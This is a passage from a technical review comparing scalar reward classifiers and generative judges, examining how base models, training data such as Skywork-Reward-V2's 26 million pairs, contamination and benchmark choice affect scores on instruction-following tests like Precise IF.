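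The table also suggests that data and base model don't explain everything. Ordinary choices of public data and base model move classifiers' scores by as much as the gap between the families, but no combination scores above 45.0, which is eight points below the judges' average.

### Pretrained and instruction-tuned starting points

A pretrained model has learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned model has had further training in answering requests. Malik and colleagues built classifiers on both kinds of model and trained each one on both data collections. The classifiers built on pretrained Llama 8B and Qwen 7B both scored 36.2 on Precise IF, while those built on the instruction-tuned versions both scored 44.4.

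The difference is only 13 prompts in each case, but a larger test set gives a similar result. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers from several versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the same preference dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, and scored them on the original RewardBench.

| Base model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
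|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 95.3 | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 |

Starting from Llama Instruct instead of the pretrained model adds 14.5 points on Chat Hard but only 1.4 on Chat. Instruction tuning therefore helps much more when the scorer must detect that a good-looking answer misses the request. This is probably because a model trained to follow instructions must represent what they require, and the scoring head can use that representation.

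Other evidence from Ahrabian and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained classifiers from 40 chat models and looked for features of a base model that predict how good its classifier will be. The base model's own score on IFEval, the test of verifiable instructions, was one of five features in their final formula. Replacing Llama with the best base model of similar size improved the overall score by 3% to 14%.

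But the best base model varies with the test. A classifier built on Tulu 3 SFT scores higher than one built on Llama Instruct on Chat Hard (70.8 to 68.2) but lower on Precise IF (38.8 to 44.4). The two experiments also used different preference data, so the tests alone may not explain the reversal.

The judges may lead because every prompted judge on RewardBench 2 is an instruction-tuned model, and most are far more capable than an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Instruction tuning adds about eight points to a classifier's score without any written verdict, which is nearly the whole gap between the family averages. However, a stronger base model did not produce a better score in the 70-billion-parameter results, which counts against this explanation.

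### What a classifier keeps from its base model

Reward training changes a base model less than one might expect. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) prompted classifiers with "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer. An earlier comparison used two classifiers from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The one built on Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest, while the one built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest.

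To see how long such differences last, Christian and colleagues trained classifiers from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 Skywork preference pairs, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. On a second dataset, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Classifiers built on Qwen still differed from both after that many pairs. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models show the same pattern in the probabilities they assign to the same words, so the difference existed before preference training.

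These results show that two classifiers with the same training data and scoring head can rank answers differently because of their base models. However, the answers were single words about values, so the results don't show how well the classifiers judge whether an answer met a constraint.

Classifiers also lean toward text from their own base model. Malik and colleagues had classifiers rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Classifiers built on Llama ranked Llama's answers higher than other classifiers did, and the same held for Qwen and Tulu. Every group of classifiers ranked the same answers, so differences in quality among the eight models don't affect the comparison. The effect is small but statistically significant. Training on the Tulu data also raised the ranking of Tulu's answers, but the effect of the base model remained when Malik and colleagues separated the classifiers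 by training data.

This lean could change scores on a benchmark that mixes answers from different models. If Llama wrote the correct answer and Qwen wrote the three wrong ones, a Llama-based classifier would have an advantage unrelated to the content. RewardBench 2's Factuality subset draws its answers from a varied pool of nine models, so such advantages should average out. Precise IF addresses the problem more directly because all four answers to a prompt come from one model, so a classifier that favors Llama's writing would raise the scores of compliant and violating answers together.

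The same design limits the effect for judges, which earlier research found to favor their own writing. So self-preference is a poor explanation for the order of the families on Precise IF. The base model still matters there, as the 36.2 and 44.4 above show.

The base model also affects how useful a classifier is for training. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with a Tulu-based classifier that scores 67.9 on RewardBench 2, and the model's average on nine tasks rose from 54.1 to 60.4. A Llama Instruct classifier with a higher benchmark score, 72.9, raised the average only to 54.5.

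### Skywork-Reward-V2 and its 26 million pairs

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B is the best evidence that data can outweigh the scoring method. It scores 66.3 on Precise IF, higher than every judge in the table, with an ordinary scoring head and the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Liu and colleagues built it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same base model with which Malik and colleagues got scores between 38.1 and 45.0.

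The main change was in the data. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained on a curated subset of 26 million. Over 99% of the collection contains prompts or answers that language models wrote.

The curation had two stages. In the first, language models described each pair's task type, how objective and how controversial the choice was, which qualities the user wanted, and how to judge the pair. Fewer than 20 trained annotators then checked pairs against these descriptions. They could use search engines and language models but had to make the final decision themselves.

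Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on the pairs labeled so far, found human-labeled pairs it got wrong, and retrieved similar unlabeled pairs. A group of language models then labeled the retrieved pairs, with up to eight similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt as examples. The team repeated this cycle eight times and accumulated about a million pairs. On objective questions, adding human guidance and retrieved examples raised the language models' agreement with human labels from 75% to 93%.

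The second stage was automatic. It kept a pair if the best classifier from the first stage agreed with the pair's original label, and otherwise had language models label the pair again. Another classifier, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided a further check. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, under 2% of the final training data.

Quantity alone achieved little. In tests on an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial model, while a model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open classifier, which had 70 billion parameters. After eight cycles of the first stage, the average benchmark score was:

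| Data after eight cycles | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 72.2 |
| Filtered by a classifier and language models only | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, and rejected labels reversed | 83.0 |

Another experiment used the Skywork training method on 39 public datasets, one at a time, and the resulting classifiers averaged between 31.3 and 66.7 on RewardBench 2. A model trained on all the public data together averaged 65.8, slightly less than the best single dataset produced. Like the averages above, these scores don't isolate instruction-following.

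It is unclear which part of the training data enabled the classifier to detect broken constraints. Information requests make up 40.4% of the tasks and coding 32.7%, and there is no category for instruction-following. But constraints can occur in any category, since a coding question may require a specific format. The written guidance for each pair may also have helped. If a prompt bans a word, good guidance would presumably mention the ban, and an answer that used the word would then be less likely to be preferred for its style.

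### The same data on other base models

Liu and colleagues trained six smaller or different base models on the same 26 million pairs, which allows a comparison in the other direction.

| Base model | Precise IF | RewardBench 2 average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40.0 | 61.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 45.6 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.0 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.2 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.1 | 78.2 |
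| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 84.1 |

(The 66.2 is the same result as the 66.3 above, rounded differently.)

The overall average rises steadily with model size, but the Precise IF score barely changes between 1 and 4 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B scores 17 points higher on Precise IF than Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size with the same training. That gap accounts for nearly half of the difference between their overall averages.

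The training data alone doesn't explain the score of 66, because six other classifiers trained on the same pairs scored between 40 and 49, roughly the same as classifiers trained on ordinary data. The base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, doesn't explain it alone either, since it scored 45 or lower when trained on other data. The high score needed both, and nobody has explained why this combination works so much better than the others.

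### Contamination as a rival explanation

The training data may have contained something close to the test, which could help explain the order. Zhilin Wang raises this concern in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025). Skywork did not release the data, its first dataset overlapped with the original RewardBench, and the new classifiers beat the previous best results across seven benchmarks at once. Wang also finds it suspicious that Llama-3.1-8B gained so much more than the newer Qwen3-8B, and suggests that the preference data may interact with something Llama had already seen.

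To guard against contamination, Liu and colleagues removed every pair that shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with a benchmark prompt. A later check covered runs as short as five, in the answers as well as the prompts, and used a language model to dismiss common phrases. It found no further contamination. Wang objects that such matching misses paraphrases, which language models can now produce easily.

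Wang tested for overfitting with 154 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions. The prompts in these pairs include an instruction to repeat the final answer letter five times. Wang deleted that instruction and the repeated letters, a change that should not affect which answer is correct.

| Classifier | Original | Without repeated letters | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40 million pairs | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
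| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 26 million pairs | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| Skywork v0.1, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| Skywork v0.2, Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The large drop occurred in an experimental version that also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed. The classifier trained on 26 million pairs, which scores 66.3 on Precise IF, had the smallest drop of the five. This test therefore gives no special reason to distrust that classifier, though the test covers only one habit on one benchmark.

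Precise IF is also less likely to be contaminated than the older tests, because its user queries were previously unpublished and RewardBench 2 came out only a month before Skywork's paper. Wang notes that nearly all the other benchmarks had been public since October 2024. Accidental overlap with Precise IF is possible but seems unlikely, and releasing the training data would let others check.

### How the spread compares with the gap between families

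Scalar classifiers built on the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, range from 38.1 when trained on the Skywork mix of 80,000 pairs to 66.3 when trained on Skywork's 26 million. That difference of 28 points, or 45 prompts, is more than three times the average judge's lead over the average classifier.

The comparison depends heavily on one model, Skywork-Reward-V2. Without it, the scores of the classifiers that Malik and colleagues built from this base model span only about seven points, less than the gap between the families. The next-best classifier in their table of leading models, from Databricks, scores 50.6. A reader who distrusts Skywork's unreleased data can conclude only that data, base model and training settings produce differences roughly as large as the gap between families.

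If the 66.3 score is genuine, it rules out one strong claim for generative judges, which is that a single number computed in one pass cannot capture whether an answer followed a precise constraint.

Generative judges still contributed to that result, because language models supplied many of the labels. Liu and colleagues also combined the verdicts of the labeling models and tested them as one large judge, which averaged 83.2 on RewardBench 2, close to the classifier's 84.1. Written judgments may therefore help produce good training pairs even when the final scorer doesn't write any.

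### Why judges are harder to vary

All these experiments keep the scoring head fixed, so they can't measure how much the head matters. Better data could raise the scores of both classifiers and judges and still leave a difference between them. For example, if a judge trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Skywork's 26 million pairs scored 75, data would explain the rise from 38 to 66, and writing a verdict would explain the other nine points. Neither Malik and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues trained such a judge or scored implicit DPO rewards.

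Prompted judges also vary widely. On Precise IF, Claude Opus 4 scores 20 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12.5 below its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Differences this large suggest that a judge's training data and base model matter too, but outside researchers can't isolate the cause. Google and Anthropic control the training, and replacing one judge with another changes the architecture, the size and all of the data at once.

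A prompted judge has no separate reward-training stage, so researchers cannot swap one set of preference pairs for another. If they train judges from open models instead, they can use the same base model and the same pairs for a scoring head and for a judge that writes verdicts.

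## What remains when classifiers and judges share a base model and data?

Several groups have trained a classifier and a generative judge from the same base model on largely the same preference pairs. On the tests closest to criterion-following, the classifier usually does about as well as the judge or better when the judge evaluates each item only once. Judges have a clearer advantage on safety and, in some experiments, on factual accuracy.

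### What a matched comparison has to hold fixed

The classifier and the judge should start from the same version of a base model, train on the same prompts, answers and labels, and receive the same criterion. Even then, the comparison can be unfair, because a base model that suits a classifier may not suit a judge. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes classifiers built on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Its developers also tried to build a judge on that model, but failed and switched to a related model that had already learned to reason before answering.

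A judge also has to learn how to write evaluations, and if a larger model supplies the examples, the judge gets training data that the classifier never had. The training method matters too. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that an untrained judge of creative writing agreed with the reference labels 60.0% of the time. Training on the judge's own successful evaluations gave 60.7%, imitating the reasoning of Qwen3-32B gave 64.7%, and reinforcement learning gave 83.2%. Whether a classifier beats "a judge trained on the same data" could therefore depend on which training method the researcher picked.

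Computation at scoring time is the hardest thing to equalize. A classifier processes each answer once, while a judge may generate thousands of tokens, and researchers often run it many times and take a vote. It makes more sense to report the judge's results at several levels of computation, such as a one-token verdict, one written evaluation and a vote over several evaluations, than to ban reasoning, which is the feature under test.

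### Early results on familiar and unfamiliar data

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, built all their models on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained four kinds on the 61,000 pairs of UltraFeedback:

- an ordinary classifier
- PairRM, which reads both answers together and returns one number for the pair
- a judge that replies with a single token, A or B
- a judge that reasons in writing before its verdict

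Mahan and colleagues trained the reasoning judge on its own evaluations of the training pairs, without a teacher model. They ran DPO with the evaluations that reached the right verdict as chosen and the others as rejected. They used DPO only to train the judge to write evaluations, so the experiment does not include an implicit DPO reward.

All four models scored about 73% to 74% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. On RewardBench, whose pairs differ from the training data, the reasoning judge scored 81.9% and the one-token judge 78.9%, while the classifier and PairRM scored lower. The reasoning judge's advantage came mainly from the Safety section, where it scored 91.0% and PairRM scored 81.8%. Mahan and colleagues describe the two judges as comparable on Chat Hard, so reasoning added little in the section closest to criterion-following.

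These scores come from a majority vote over 32 evaluations. With a single evaluation, the reasoning judge scores 78.5% on RewardBench and no longer outscores the one-token judge. Voting should matter much less for a one-token judge, since one pass already gives the probability of each verdict.

One example shows the kind of error that training can fix. A user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer is "Dolphin and shark", and the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge preferred the longer list because it had more detail. The trained judge also noted that the short answer lacked depth, but chose it because the user had asked for two species.

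A second experiment used UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic problems. On UltraInteract pairs held out from training, the classifier scored about 94% and the reasoning judge 90.2%. On the Reasoning section of RewardBench, the reasoning judge scored 87.2%, the one-token judge 70.8%, and the classifier less than 50%. An untrained judge scored 76.6%, so the classifier and the one-token judge did worse after training than a judge with no training.

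A score below chance suggests that the classifier learned a cue that favors the worse response on the new test. One possible cue is authorship. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, only the faulty solutions are model-written, so a classifier that favored model-written solutions would do badly there.

In these experiments, better teachers did not produce better judges. A judge trained to imitate GPT-4's evaluations scored 70.5% on RewardBench, while one trained on its own successful evaluations scored about 77%. Mahan and colleagues suspect that models handle new tasks poorly after learning reasoning they would not have written themselves. So although teacher-written reasoning gives a judge extra training data that a classifier lacks, it does not always improve the judge.

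### A scoring head that can read a criterion

An ordinary classifier receives no criterion apart from the user's prompt. If it scores lower than a judge that does receive one, the cause could be the scoring head or the missing criterion. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia, who created PrincipleBench, trained a scalar model that separates these two possible causes.

Their training data started as people's comments on pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3 turned each comment into short principles, each labeled yes or no. For instance, a complaint that code lacked inline comments became "includes inline comments: no". The model had to quote the words that supported each principle, and the team discarded principles whose quotes did not match the comment. The team also dropped partly met principles and kept the rest only if all of an answer's annotators had made a similar point. This cut about 1.2 million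 principles to 100,000, or 33,000 after merging equivalent ones. The majority vote of three volunteers matched the extracted label in 88.9% of 126 samples.

The scalar model's reward is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No", which is equivalent to a linear scoring head. The principle is part of the model's input, so the same answer can get different scores under different principles.

Suppose an answer is clear but repeats a paragraph. Under "clarity of expression", the model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.9, for a reward of 2.2. Under "avoidance of repetition", the probability might be 0.2 and the reward −1.4. A model with a scoring head can therefore still take the criterion into account.

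Wang and colleagues compared this model with an ordinary classifier and two reasoning judges. The last column shows results on the part of PrincipleBench where one answer misses a requirement in the prompt.

| Model | Base model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench | Missed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | Llama-3.3-70B | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Scalar model with principles | Llama-3.3-70B | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 | 90.0 |
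| Judge with principles | Qwen3-32B | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| Earlier Nvidia judge | Llama-3.3-Nemotron-49B | 82.7 | 75.1 | 82.1 | 82.7 |

Reading a principle helps most clearly on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the worse answer is more elaborate. The ordinary classifier gets 64.2% of these right, the scalar model with principles 80.5%, and the Qwen judge 83.4%. The scalar model with principles therefore closes most of the gap between the classifier and the judge without writing any reasoning. Part of its gain over the classifier comes from the change of labels, since a version trained on the single principle of helpfulness gets 72.2%.

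The team chose a different principle for each part of a benchmark, which gives the scorer information about how that part is graded. Some principles don't fit the questions well. For example, the team used "ethical compliance" for JudgeBench's reasoning questions, perhaps because it scored well. With "accuracy of information" as the principle for every part, the scalar model falls to 70.9% on JudgeBench, only two points above the ordinary classifier, but it keeps most of its advantage on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where it scores 79.6%.

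Base model size also affects how much the principles help. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version with principles beat the ordinary classifier by only 1.1 points on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

The order reverses on PrincipleBench, where the judges do worst. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models are trained mostly on problems with a correct answer, so they give too much weight to correctness when the principle concerns something else. The judge scores 79.7% on relevance and 82.1% on avoiding repetition, while the scalar model with principles scores 94.9% and 100%.

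However, PrincipleBench is a weak test of whether a scorer uses its principle. The ordinary classifier never sees the principle and still gets 89.5%, presumably because the answer that meets the principle is usually also better overall. The benchmark's pairs also come from a held-out part of the dataset Nvidia trained the classifier on. On missed requirements, the principle makes no useful difference (90.7% without it and 90.0% with it), unsurprisingly, since those requirements are already in the user's prompt.

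Neither judge exactly matches the classifier either. One has a Qwen base model. The other is a closer match because it was trained on the same prompts and answers as the classifier and has a base model related to Llama-3.3-70B. This closer match trails the classifier by eight points on missed requirements.

Part of that gap could come from the scoring rule, because PrincipleBench gives a judge that compares two answers credit only if it picks the better answer in both orders. This rule can lower scores. On JudgeBench, RewardAnything gets 77.1% with the better answer first, 65.1% with it second, and 62.6% when both orders must be right. The Qwen judge rates answers one at a time, so order can't affect it, but it still trails the classifier by 6.7 points on missed requirements.

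The difference in compute is much larger than any difference in accuracy. The judges are much slower at scoring, and training on an eight-GPU machine took 24 hours for the scalar model with principles, 30 hours for the ordinary classifier and 512 hours for the Qwen judge.

### Critiques, and who writes them

Hybrid models allow a more direct test of whether writing a critique helps. A hybrid first writes a critique of an answer, and its scoring head then reads both. *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared these hybrids with plain classifiers, all built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Four other models answered 10,000 prompts from a Skywork dataset, and a teacher, either GPT-4o or Qwen3-14B, labeled pairs of those answers.

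| Scorer | Chat Hard, GPT-4o as teacher | Chat Hard, Qwen3-14B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 37.7 | 43.4 |
| Reads its own critique (CLoud) | 37.1 | 39.7 |
| Reads the teacher's critique (SynRM) | 47.6 | 57.0 |
| Learns from teacher's edits, writes nothing (RM-Distiller) | 51.1 | 55.0 |

The small model didn't improve when it read its own critique, but it gained 10 to 14 points when it read the teacher's. In a second setup, which used the dataset's original answers and labels, the plain classifier scored 71.3, while the version with its own critiques scored 66.0 or 67.3, depending on the teacher. A critique seems to help only if its writer can spot the problem, and a model with 3 billion parameters often can't. SynRM also takes more work to score answers than a plain classifier, because the teacher has to write a critique of every new answer.

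The last row belongs to the method that Zhou and colleagues propose. The teacher takes a rejected answer and fixes it with as few changes as possible. One rejected answer tells the user to get the last element of a Python list with L[0], and the corrected version differs only in having L[-1]. With pairs this similar, the classifier can't learn to rely on length or style. The teacher also rates both answers, and training makes the gap between the classifier's scores match the gap between the ratings:

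loss = ((r_chosen − r_rejected) − (s_chosen − s_rejected))²

where s is the teacher's rating. The model also keeps its output layer and continues to practice writing the teacher's answers, so that reward training doesn't erode its grasp of language.

Zhou and colleagues tested instruction-following with IFBench, a reward-model benchmark that shares its name with the source of RewardBench 2's constraints. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scores 36.9 as a prompted judge, 50.2 or 52.5 as a plain classifier, and 57.9 or 57.7 as a classifier with the full method. Its teachers score 50.8 (GPT-4o) and 54.2 (Qwen3-14B) as prompted judges, so the small classifier outscores both when it uses the full method.

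That result is stronger evidence for the value of the training data than for the value of classifiers. The prompted 3B judge had no reward training, while the classifier learned from the teacher's labels, edits, ratings and answers. A judge trained on the same material might have improved as much, but Zhou and colleagues did not train one.

In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared a classifier and a judge that were both built on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained on the same labeled pairs. (This is a different Wang from the first author of PrincipleBench.) The judge did significantly better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but the dataset also includes human-written explanations, which only the judge could learn from.

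Most of this judge's advantage disappeared when the two models supplied rewards for reinforcement learning. A judge's score is usually the probability of its verdict token. After a page of reasoning in favor of answer A, that probability is close to 1 whether A is slightly better or far better. A classifier's score reflects the size of that difference more accurately. Scoring each answer by how many other answers it beats in the judge's comparisons works better than using the token probability, and it raised the trained model's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.8% to 41.3%.

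### The closest match on instruction-following

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), which introduced DeepSeek-GRM, reports results for several rival designs rebuilt on Gemma-2-27B with as much of the same training data as each could use. The results cover Chat Hard and the IFEval pairs from Preference Proxy Evaluations, which makes this the best available test of the families on criterion-following.

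| Scorer built on Gemma-2-27B | IFEval pairs | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 66.0 | 86.2 |
| PairRM | 62.9 | 86.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one evaluation | 59.8 | 78.3 |
| Judge that picks A or B, one evaluation | 56.8 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, vote over 8 | 61.6 | 80.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, guided vote over 8 | 69.9 | 85.7 |

With one evaluation per item, the classifier beats DeepSeek-GRM by 6.2 points on IFEval and 7.9 on Chat Hard. The IFEval test is large enough that the 6.2-point gap is unlikely to be noise.

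The remaining differences in training should mostly have helped the judges. Both judges and the classifier trained on the same preference data, about 237,000 examples, except for items in formats that some of them couldn't use. The judges also trained on 1.07 million general instruction examples and 186,000 evaluations sampled from DeepSeek-V2.5, a larger model. Since the base model, Gemma-2-27B, had only been pretrained, the instruction data may simply have taught the judges to follow requests, which a classifier doesn't need to do.

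A plain vote over eight evaluations adds less than three points on either test. The guided vote does much better because it counts only the half of the evaluations that a second reward model selects. With it, DeepSeek-GRM scores 3.9 points above the classifier on IFEval and 0.5 below it on Chat Hard. Going from 8 evaluations to 32 adds only half a point on IFEval. Scoring each item this way takes eight written evaluations and another trained model, so the result no longer compares one judge with one classifier.

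The developers say their judge can fail on principles that involve calculation or pattern matching, and they suggest giving it tools such as a code interpreter. Counting sentences and finding a banned letter are tasks of this kind. Showing the judge a correct reference answer helps less with instructions than with mathematics. It raises accuracy to 97.5% on MATH but only to 75.9% on IFEval, probably because seeing one compliant answer does little to help the judge tell whether a differently worded one complies.

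The same classifier does much worse on safety. It scores 75.7% on RewardBench's Safety section, compared with 88.0% for DeepSeek-GRM. On another benchmark's pairwise test of harmlessness, it scores 51.0%, close to chance, while DeepSeek-GRM scores 76.1%. A judge may therefore be the better choice overall even if it scores lower on instruction following.

### The size and direction of the gap

With one evaluation per item, a reasonable estimate of the classifier's lead on criterion-following is about six points. The lead is six to eight points with the Gemma models, and eight points on missed requirements in Nvidia's less closely matched comparison. By contrast, with the Llama models from Mahan and colleagues, the reasoning judge at least equaled the classifier on Chat Hard, but it needed a vote over 32 evaluations to do so.

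This estimate doesn't overturn the judges' 8.7-point lead on Precise IF. Classifiers already led by about 3.5 points on the IFEval pairs when Frick and colleagues compared unmatched models, so matching the base model and data confirmed that order. None of these experiments includes results on Precise IF. The judges' lead on it could come from stronger base models, or judges may handle violations of a single constraint better than the mix of errors in the IFEval pairs.

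*OpenRubrics* (2025) argues that judges with written rubrics capture detailed constraints better than scalar models. A language model trained on rewards from the paper's 8-billion-parameter judge scored 30.3 on a test of complex instructions, compared with 28.2 for the next-best method. This is a practical success, but the competing methods differ in other ways besides whether they write out their evaluations.

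Judges may also benefit more than classifiers from larger base models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that scalar models lead at 7 to 8 billion parameters but improve little up to 70 billion, while judges improve substantially between 7 and 32 billion. The Gemma classifier still led on instructions at 27 billion. But Gemma-2 was not trained to reason at length before answering, and results with Llama-3.3-70B suggest that judges depend on that training more than classifiers do.

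## Does the order survive a change of benchmark, prompt or sample?

Matched experiments help separate the effect of the scoring method from that of the training data, but most people choose a reward model from a leaderboard. A model's rank there also depends on the benchmark, the judge prompts, the number of test items and, for a few models, the model family.

### One classifier and one judge on different benchmarks

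In October 2024, the classifier Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard. Chen and colleagues compiled RewardBench and RM-Bench scores for it and other models, including GPT-4o as a prompted judge.

| Test | Skywork classifier | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 91.4 | 76.1 |
| RewardBench, overall | 93.8 | 86.7 |
| RM-Bench, overall | 67.3 | 72.5 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 69.5 | 67.2 |
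| RM-Bench, safety | 91.9 | 91.7 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 54.7 | 67.5 |
| RM-Bench, code | 53.2 | 63.6 |

The classifier leads GPT-4o by 15.3 points on Chat Hard but trails it by 5.2 on RM-Bench. The whole deficit comes from mathematics and code, and the classifier is slightly ahead on chat. Reliance on style probably doesn't explain the deficit, because RM-Bench keeps style from giving away the right answer, and a classifier that relied on it should trail on chat too.

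The order of the two families as a whole reverses in the same way. The compiled scores cover six classifiers and eight trained judges from other teams. On RewardBench, the classifiers average 88.9 and the trained judges 82.3, and five of the six classifiers beat every judge. On RM-Bench, the classifiers average 64.8 and the trained judges 70.8, and seven of the eight trained judges beat every classifier. The judges' lead again comes from mathematics (about 14 points) and code (about 8), while the families score within a point of each other on chat and safety. The judges are also newer. Most use a base model from 2025, while the classifiers date from 2024.

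On Precise IF, Skywork's Gemma classifier scores 40.3, 18th among the 21 leading models on RewardBench 2. Rescaled so that guessing is 0% and a perfect result is 100%, its score is 20%, compared with 83% on Chat Hard and 91% on Focus. Its skill at rejecting answers to the wrong question carries over from Chat Hard to Focus, which has a similar design, but not to catching banned letters or missing emoji on Precise IF.

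Changing the benchmark can reorder models even within one family. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on one public dataset at a time for their Skywork-Reward-V2 paper. The classifier trained on the Prometheus 2 data scored higher than the one trained on the HelpSteer data on RewardBench (86.0 versus 78.8), but lower on RewardBench 2 (51.0 versus 55.8).

### Signs of fitting to the first RewardBench

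Malik and colleagues compared models' scores on the two versions of RewardBench. The scores agreed more closely for classifiers they trained themselves than for outside models. They had not optimized their own classifiers for the benchmarks, so they suggest that outside developers may have fitted their models to the first version.

This is weak evidence on its own, because correlations tend to be higher when the models differ widely in quality. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained some classifiers on reversed labels, and these did very badly on both versions of the benchmark. The correlation between the two versions is 0.97 for 17 of their classifiers, but about 0.90 without the three worst. Outside models on a leaderboard are mostly good, so their correlation would be lower even if nobody had fitted a model to the benchmark.

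A comparison of two classifiers built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives some further support. Skywork's first classifier scores 92.5 on RewardBench, and one from Malik and colleagues scores 88.9. On RewardBench 2, they score 73.1 and 72.8, so Skywork's lead shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.3.

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that filtering 80,000 training pairs down to 66,000 raised the RewardBench scores of its Llama and Gemma classifiers to 94.9 and 96.3. Adding 20,000 selected pairs raised the scores to 95.5 and 96.8. The team did not release these versions because they needed more testing, and noted that the high scores might reflect overfitting.

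They also compared eight loss functions by their RewardBench scores and found that the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss did best overall. Choosing data or settings by benchmark score can fit a model to that benchmark even if the training data contains no test items.

Training data can also resemble a test without copying it. Liu and colleagues trained the same two base models on three collections and got very different results on Chat Hard:

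| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K, an earlier public mix | 67.3 | 71.7 |
| Skywork's 378,000 pairs before selection | 84.5 | 87.5 |
| Skywork's selected 80,000 pairs | 87.3 | 91.4 |

Scores on the easier Chat section fell by about two points between the first row and the last. Skywork's selected data include about 8,500 pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset whose rejected answers look well written but contain specific errors. Chat Hard poses much the same problem, so these pairs probably account for part of the gain on Chat Hard.

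Training on such pairs is legitimate, and the resulting classifiers also do well on Focus. But a high Chat Hard score partly reflects how well the training data suit that test. The two classifiers trained on the same data scored only 42.5 (Llama) and 40.3 (Gemma) on Precise IF.

### The overlap between Skywork's data and RewardBench

While Liu and colleagues were writing their paper, the RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the benchmark. These prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset that developers created by giving Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct only the text that normally precedes a user's message and letting it generate both a request and an answer.

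The RewardBench team suspects that Llama's training data included prompts from the benchmark. LLMBar, the source of most of Chat Hard, contains prompts from Alpaca, a widely used training set. The overlap may therefore affect Chat Hard, the section closest to criterion-following, but the published counts do not break it down by section.

A script from RewardBench's maintainers searched for shared runs of about seven to 13 words.

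| Dataset | Matching training prompts | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Skywork version 0.1 | 5,402 | 673 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork version 0.2 | 445 | 460 |

For version 0.2, Liu and colleagues removed every matching pair from Magpie Ultra, which left about 77,000 pairs. This eliminated 92% of the matching training prompts but only about a third of the matches on the RewardBench side, counted by prompt. They consider the remaining overlap minor and probably harmless.

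The overall RewardBench score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for the Llama classifier and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the Gemma one after the team removed the overlap. If the overlap had inflated the scores, they should have fallen. On Chat Hard, Llama gained 1.1 points and Gemma lost 1.5, or about five and seven of the 456 pairs. Removing all the remaining matches made almost no further difference. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of removing the overlap, because the team also used a validation set to decide when to stop the new training runs.

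The result is less surprising because only the prompts overlapped. Llama wrote the answers in Magpie Ultra, and another reward model ranked them, so the classifier did not see the benchmark's answer pairs. A classifier that Liu and colleagues later trained on Magpie Ultra alone scores 68.1 on RewardBench, 17 points below one trained on UltraFeedback, though they may have removed the pairs with overlapping prompts before training.

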